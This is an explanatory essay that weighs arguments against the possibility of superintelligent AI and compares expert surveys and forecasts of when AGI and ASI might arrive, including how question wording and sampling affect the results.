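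Later evidence counts against his suggestion that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau. When he made it in December 2025, the best verified score on ARC-AGI-2 was 54 percent, and by July 2026 it was 92.5 percent. METR later estimated that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. His forecast that scaling will soon become unaffordable remains open until the end of 2027.

Dettmers himself thinks AI is useful. The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) summarises a January 2026 debate in which he told listeners to "use agents or be left behind". Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. He and Fu agreed that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it. A person could accept his whole economic argument and still expect machines to take over much of today's desk work.

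### Faster, but not of a higher kind

Deutsch, whose principle implies that machines can think, doubts that any machine could think in a way that people could never understand. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as "universal explainers". He thinks the ability to create explanations does not come in degrees, and that a mind with this ability can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain, given enough time and a way to store notes. On his view, an AI could have the same ability and use it faster, with a better memory, but could not have a higher level of it.

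*AGI isn't close*, an essay for the Future Fund Worldview Prize, combines Deutsch's ideas with those of the philosopher Karl Popper to argue that people must learn much more before they can program a machine to create explanations. This claim is about what people don't know now, and Deutsch's own view allows that someone could learn it.

Nobody has shown that people are universal explainers. Deutsch can point to how much science has explained, but if some explanations were beyond us, we couldn't give an example of one. Notes may not help enough, because a person could check each line of a million-line proof and still not understand why the theorem is true.

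Even if Deutsch is right that people could eventually understand everything a machine discovered, they couldn't compete with one that thought much faster than they did. A person with pencil, paper and unlimited patience could carry out the same calculations as Deep Blue, but at one position a minute, a single second of its work would take about 380 years. An old home computer with enough storage could run a modern weather model, but the forecast would arrive long after the weather. A machine that thought like a good scientist but a million times faster would get through 114 years of thought in an hour.

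His view rules out an ASI with ideas we could never understand. All six definitions compared earlier are about performance, and none requires ideas beyond our understanding.

### Intelligence in its surroundings

François Chollet, who later designed the ARC tests, argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence always belongs to a particular body, environment and culture. Most of what people can do depends on language, books, tools and other people, so a brilliant brain achieves little by itself. He noted that many people with exceptional IQs do nothing exceptional. He also pointed out that science already improves its own methods, yet in his view it progresses at a roughly steady rate while its resources grow exponentially.

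Chollet's argument is a good one against an isolated machine gaining unlimited power by thought alone, but it is weaker against a machine with access to the same libraries, laboratories and colleagues as a scientist, which is how companies already use AI. Brains also matter when the surroundings are the same. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son. After nine months she responded to dozens of spoken phrases, but she never learned to speak. If a modest difference between brains can matter that much in one household, his argument gives no reason to think that human brains are the best that any surroundings could support.

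The writer Kevin Kelly argued in his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* that minds can't be ranked on a single scale from mice to people to machines, because intelligence has many dimensions. Squirrels, for example, can remember where they buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do. He also argued that any design involves trade-offs, so no mind can be best at everything.

Kelly's first point rules out definitions that rely on one overall score, such as an IQ of 1,000. It doesn't rule out comparing abilities task by task, as the earlier discussion of Riemer and Peter's "no single ladder" showed. The point would be wrong if it meant that one mind can never be far more capable than another. People and squirrels have different strengths, but people are far more capable, enough to control whether the squirrels' habitat survives.

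The point about trade-offs is stronger, since recent models are indeed much better at some things than others. Yet GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 in seven of the ten domains of *A Definition of AGI* and lower in none, so developers can at least sometimes improve many abilities together. If one network couldn't combine them all, engineers could put several specialised systems behind a single interface, much as a hospital employs both surgeons and radiologists.

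### What each argument would exclude

Even if all these arguments were sound, most would leave room for some machine that people would reasonably call superintelligent. Landgrebe and Smith make the broadest claim, that machines can't reach even general human ability. The best replies don't prove that anyone can build an ASI, because a bad argument for impossibility can still have a true conclusion.

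| Argument | Kind of impossibility | What it would exclude, if sound | Strongest reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | Mathematical | An ordinary program that beats people at every intellectual activity, as Good required | People don't know that their own reasoning is consistent |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | Mathematical | A machine that learns human-like behaviour from examples in a practical amount of time | The proof covers arbitrary data, but human behaviour has structure |
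| Landgrebe and Smith | Scientific | Any machine with general human ability, and so any ASI that needs it | Brains cope without a complete model, and machines may too |
| Dettmers | Physical and economic | Runaway self-improvement, and affordable machines that do all physical work | Nobody has shown that the limits for machines are near the human level |
| Deutsch | Conceptual | A mind whose ideas people could never understand | Greater speed and memory are enough to outperform people |
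| Chollet | Conceptual | An isolated mind that rapidly improves itself | AI systems can use the same tools and institutions as people |
| Kelly | Conceptual | Superiority on a single scale of intelligence | Testers can compare machines with people task by task |

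## What do AI researchers forecast, and what were they asked?

Since nobody has shown that superintelligence is inevitable or impossible, people often ask experts when they expect it. Most published forecasts are about human-level AI, which surveys have named and defined in several ways. Only a few surveys have covered superintelligence.

### An early survey on the step to superintelligence

Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked about both in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they wrote to people who had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, members of a Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI authors. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied.

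Müller and Bostrom defined human-level AI as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by sometime around 2040 to 2050, and a 90 percent chance by 2075. Respondents then had to assume that such a machine existed and estimate how soon a machine would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10 percent chance within two years and a 75 percent chance within thirty.

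The 75 percent estimate assumes that human-level AI has already arrived, so it is not by itself a forecast of superintelligence. Someone who held both median views, and thought the 75 percent applied no matter when human-level AI arrived, would give superintelligence at least a 37.5 percent chance by 2080 (0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375).

The threshold was also fairly low. A machine that far outdid everyone in 60 percent of professions but performed badly in the rest would have met it, though not Bostrom's own definition, which requires superiority in virtually all domains. Enthusiasm may also have affected the answers, since people who attend a conference on AGI probably take the idea seriously. The most-cited authors were more doubtful, with a median estimate of 50 percent on the thirty-year question.

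### AI Impacts' four surveys

The research project AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys. It writes to people who have published at leading AI conferences and asks when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) will exist, which it defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to ignore tasks for which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

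*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 edition of the survey. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest edition, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives that edition's main results in Hungarian. The surveys also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation.

| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable by |
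|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026, 21 months after collecting them, so the respondents had not seen any of the models released in 2025 or 2026. News reports that presented 2042 as researchers' current forecast were already out of date when they were published.

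The dates in the table come from combined forecasts and are not a consensus either. Each respondent's answers give a curve of rising probability over time, and AI Impacts averages the curves. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90 percent chance by 2042 and another gives it 10 percent, their average is 50 percent, which neither believes. The combined 2023 forecast was also spread over decades, with a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027.

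HLMI is much harder to achieve than AGI under most definitions, although reports often call these dates forecasts of AGI. Machines that beat human workers at every task would meet most of Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, except that he required it to "far" surpass humans. HLMI is harder than ASI in one respect, because "every task" includes physical work. A machine could outthink all of humanity and still not count as HLMI if it lacked a body capable of that work.

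### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

In the latest survey, the 50 percent date for automating all occupations is 56 years later than the date for HLMI. Logically, it should be no later, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation.

Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and ways of asking may contribute. One possible reason is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered specific ones, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a priest or a kindergarten teacher will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "tasks" in general.

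The word "task" may also remind AI researchers of benchmarks, on which they have seen machines improve every year, while "occupation" brings to mind everything a job involves, including customers, accidents and office politics. Some respondents may have decided that an occupation involves more than its tasks. If so, the two dates don't contradict each other, but the HLMI question leaves out much of what people do at work.

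Another change in wording also moved the dates. Some respondents had to name the year when the chance would reach 50 percent, while others had to give the chance for a particular year. AI Futures Project calls the differences "huge" and takes them as a sign that most of the experts haven't thought much about forecasting AGI. That seems right, since someone with a settled view should give roughly the same answer to both versions. Someone who has to make up a number on the spot may rely on whatever the question brings to mind.

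The midpoint of the two answers, 2070, shouldn't be reported as the respondents' forecast, because they may not have a stable belief about the date. The trend is more informative than any single date because AI Impacts kept its questions nearly identical from one survey to the next. The HLMI date moved 19 years closer between 2016 and 2024, and the date for all occupations moved 66 years closer between 2022 and 2024.

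### After machines can do everything

AI Impacts also asked what would follow HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, reports median estimates of a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would dramatically increase within two years of HLMI and an 80 percent chance that it would within thirty years.

The respondents also judged a version of Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. It says that once AI systems do nearly all research, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Opinions were spread almost evenly:

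| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

These answers are consistent if many researchers expected technological progress to accelerate greatly but thought this would take more than five years. The answers don't show how many researchers expected superintelligence, because faster progress could come from a large number of machines that were each only slightly better than people.

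The 2022 survey asked about ability more directly. Its median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within thirty years of HLMI. Müller and Bostrom's figure was higher, at 75 percent, but their condition was easier because it covered only "most professions". Their question also started from a much weaker machine. The surveys reached different kinds of people too, so nobody can say how much of the 15-point difference comes from the wording.

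### A poll that asked about ASI by name

Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI and ASI separately. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), in Romanian, gives the survey's definitions. AGI meant a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained on. ASI meant a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields.

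Twenty-two percent of the researchers thought AGI already existed, and another 24 percent expected it within two years. Only 6 percent thought ASI existed. About 21 percent expected ASI in six to ten years, and 13 percent thought it could take more than 25 years.

The sample is small. Six percent of 103 respondents is six people, and a different sample could easily have produced 2 or 12 percent. The poll was also open to anyone who had contributed to a paper on AI, even an unreviewed one. But the difference between 22 and 6 percent is too large to be chance, and both figures came from the same group in the same week, so the respondents evidently distinguished AGI from ASI.

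The poll also asked what reaching each stage would take. Fifty-two percent said that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19 percent thought present methods were enough, and 26 percent thought they might be. For ASI, the share who said a breakthrough was necessary rose to 70 percent, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*

A better-known figure seems to show more doubt. In 2025, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked 475 people, mostly academics, whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, and 76 percent said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

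Researchers may have become more optimistic between the two polls, but they could also have given both answers without changing their minds. Someone who expects AGI to need larger models plus several modest new ideas would tell the AAAI that scaling alone is unlikely to work, and tell Cybernews that no fundamental breakthrough is necessary. The AAAI asked about only one method, so its 76 percent doesn't show that experts think AGI won't happen, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. In the Cybernews poll, only 4 percent said nobody could build AGI.

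### A panel that votes on whether AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, regularly surveys a fixed panel of AI scientists, industry figures, economists and policy researchers. The panel also includes "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

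For this round, AGI meant a commercially available system that met two requirements. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and it had to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panel estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of its members would agree that such a system existed, and then the year in which this would happen if it happened at all.

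The median expert gave an 80 percent chance and a median year of 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

A headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would be wrong, because that year assumes that AGI arrives this century. Treating the median answers as if they came from one person gives a rough correction:

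chance by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent

chance by 2039 = 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent

This person's overall chance would reach 50 percent in the late 2050s.

A footnote in the Institute's summary describes AGI differently, as a system that exceeds "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. A machine that met the main text's standard could still do worse than a tenth of the people in each profession, and the best of them can be far ahead of someone at the 90th percentile. Meeting the footnote's standard would therefore bring a machine close to some definitions of superintelligence.

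Forecasts about a panel's future opinion are also easy to misread. In an earlier round, experts predicted what share of their panel would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030. The average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to choose "rapid". A discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the Institute at first reported this as a 23 percent probability of rapid progress, but corrected it after readers objected. An expert would have answered 23 percent if they were certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel would choose "rapid", which rules out a majority choosing it. An expert who saw a 23 percent chance that everyone would choose "rapid", and otherwise no one, would have given the same answer.

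The panel question that comes closest to superintelligence is about AI's impact. The Institute rates impact on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 (a "technology of the century"), agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave an 11 percent chance that AI would reach level 10 by 2040. A superintelligence that ran the economy would presumably reach that level, but one that its developers confined to a laboratory might not.

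### The AI Futures Project and prediction sites

The AI Futures Project forecasts ASI itself, which it defines as AI that is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional. Its forecasters built a model instead of surveying other people. In the model, AI systems first take over coding, then take over choosing research directions, and then improve themselves.

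In December 2025 the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a median date of mid-2032 for the automation of coding at a leading AI company. He saw a 10 percent chance that this would happen by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance that it would take until after 2085. He put the chance of ASI within one year of that automation at 30 percent, and within three years at 60 percent. If the 60 percent figure applies no matter when coding is automated, his forecast implies at least a 30 percent chance of ASI by mid-2035 (0.5 × 0.6).

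Those numbers mix the model's output with his own judgement. The model gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding, and he added more than a year to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. He shortened the model's timeline for the later steps, raising the chance of ASI within three years of automated coding from 43 to 60 percent, mainly because the model left out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

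Simpler extrapolations give early dates too. According to the AI Futures Project, the leading AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters give this extrapolation some weight but acknowledge that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off. They also can't say how much revenue would indicate AGI.

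A combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where members of the public make predictions, gave AGI a 50 percent chance by 2030. Combining such forecasts is awkward because the questions differ. One Metaculus question requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. Another, about "weakly general" AI, doesn't require the car. A system that did brilliant mathematics but had no robot body would fail the stricter criteria for a reason that has little to do with superintelligence.

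### Who answers, and who gains

For its latest survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. It then removed people it had invited by mistake. A low response rate does no harm if the people who reply resemble those who don't, but this is hard to check. Suppose that 60 percent of those who replied expected HLMI by 2045 and only 40 percent of the others did. The true figure for everyone invited would be 42 percent:

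0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 40 = 42

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust the method is because of misunderstandings. A large sample wouldn't correct a bias toward optimists, because they could be overrepresented at any sample size.

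Another gap in the sample probably has the opposite effect, making the forecast dates later. Portfolio notes that frontier AI companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds the researchers it surveys, so their staff are probably underrepresented. Those staff tend to expect powerful AI sooner. According to the AI Futures Project, the boldest forecasts from Anthropic and OpenAI were for 2027 and 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the Forecasting Research Institute's paper on its panel, reports that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' statements about imminent superintelligence.

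The laboratories have an interest in attracting investors with early forecasts, but their staff also see models months before anyone else does. METR estimated, partly from models the public couldn't use, that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, and academics had no access to that evidence. Both the interest and the access lead to early forecasts, so we can't tell from a laboratory's early date which of them produced it.

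Other forecasters have interests too. An academic with grants for an alternative to large language models has a reason to think that large language models will soon fail. The AI Futures Project became famous for a scenario called *AI 2027* and would look good if it came true.

### Track records

For sixty years, researchers have predicted machines as capable as people, and the first dates they gave were much too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. No one did, and his is one of the few clear forecasts of superintelligence whose date has passed.

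Recent errors have mostly been in the other direction. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts in the field gave 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

A single surprise is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3 percent to each of a hundred events should see about two of them happen. But if AI does better than expected in most of the surprises, the forecasters are probably biased. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reported that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating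 progress.

When the spring 2026 survey round began, the longest time horizon that METR had measured at an 80 percent success rate was 1.5 hours. Experts expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours in 2030, which was fewer than two doublings away from that model's, since two doublings would give 12.4 hours.

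The panel could be wrong about every benchmark and still be right about its 2050 date for AGI, because models may improve much faster on benchmarks than at most of an accountant's or a manager's job. Still, experts who have repeatedly underestimated benchmark progress should be less confident when they forecast progress that we can't measure.

Forecasters who expect rapid progress have also made wrong predictions. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg both predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks this group's method, which compares computers with the brain, has a "surprisingly good track record". But Moravec's 2010 prediction was wrong, and Kurzweil's and Legg's dates haven't passed, so those two forecasts look good mainly to people who already believe AGI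 is near.

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved later and then earlier. Its April 2025 model put the automation of coding in 2027 or 2028. In December the project moved the date about three to five years later, and said that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier in August. The project's November update, listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The project honestly publishes such changes, which most forecasters don't do. But a date that moved by several years because the project improved its model could move again for the same reason.

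80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts from five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates of the time to AGI in recent years. It judged no group's forecasts reliable enough to rule AGI in or out before 2030. The shared shift isn't strong evidence that AGI is closer than previously thought, because all five groups were watching the same models improve and reading one another's forecasts.

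### Definitions or beliefs about the world?

Nobody has asked one group of people to forecast when ASI would arrive under several definitions, so no one can calculate what share of the spread in forecasts comes from definitions. Comparing existing forecasts still gives a rough idea.

| What differs | What stays the same | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Every task" or "all occupations" | The survey, December 2024 | 56 years |
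| AGI or ASI | The poll, October 2026 | 22% or 6% say it exists |
| The year of the survey, 2016 or 2024 | The HLMI question | 19 years |
| Lifland's early and late dates, with a 10% chance beyond each | The person and the event | About 57 years |

The largest difference in forecasts caused by wording is as large as one well-informed forecaster's uncertainty about a single event. It comes from how people respond to a question when they have no settled answer, and not really from a difference of definition, since machines that can do every task can do every occupation. A more exact definition of ASI therefore wouldn't remove the difference.

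Real differences in definition matter most in claims about whether AGI already exists. More than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought it did, while the Institute's median expert gave it a 20 percent chance of existing by 2039. The poll defined AGI as a system as good as a well-trained person across a wide range of tasks, whereas the Institute's definition required one that beats the 90th percentile in every office job at a limited price. Someone could easily think that GPT-6 Astra meets the poll's definition and that a system meeting the Institute's is decades away.

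Definitions explain much less of the disagreement about the future. If they explained most of it, harder achievements would have later forecast dates. HLMI is harder than the Institute's AGI because it includes physical work and has to beat people at every task, yet AI Impacts' respondents dated HLMI to 2042 and the Institute's experts dated AGI to 2050 at the earliest. Lifland gave ASI at least a 30 percent chance by 2035, which is more than the median expert gave AGI by 2039. ASI is much harder than AGI, so making the definitions match would widen the gap between these two forecasts. A small part of the gap could come from the Institute's conditions about price and commercial release, which a secret ASI wouldn't meet.

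Experts also disagree when the definition leaves little room for argument. In 2025 the Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81 percent, and another quarter gave 30 percent or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all their questions, about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The experts had all answered the same questions, so most of the disagreement must reflect different beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

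Lifland and the median expert therefore disagree mainly about how AI will develop, and probably about recursive improvement in particular. He thinks ASI is more likely than not within three years after coding is automated. Someone who expects experiments, factories and customers to slow that process can accept his definition of ASI and still forecast it several decades later than he does.
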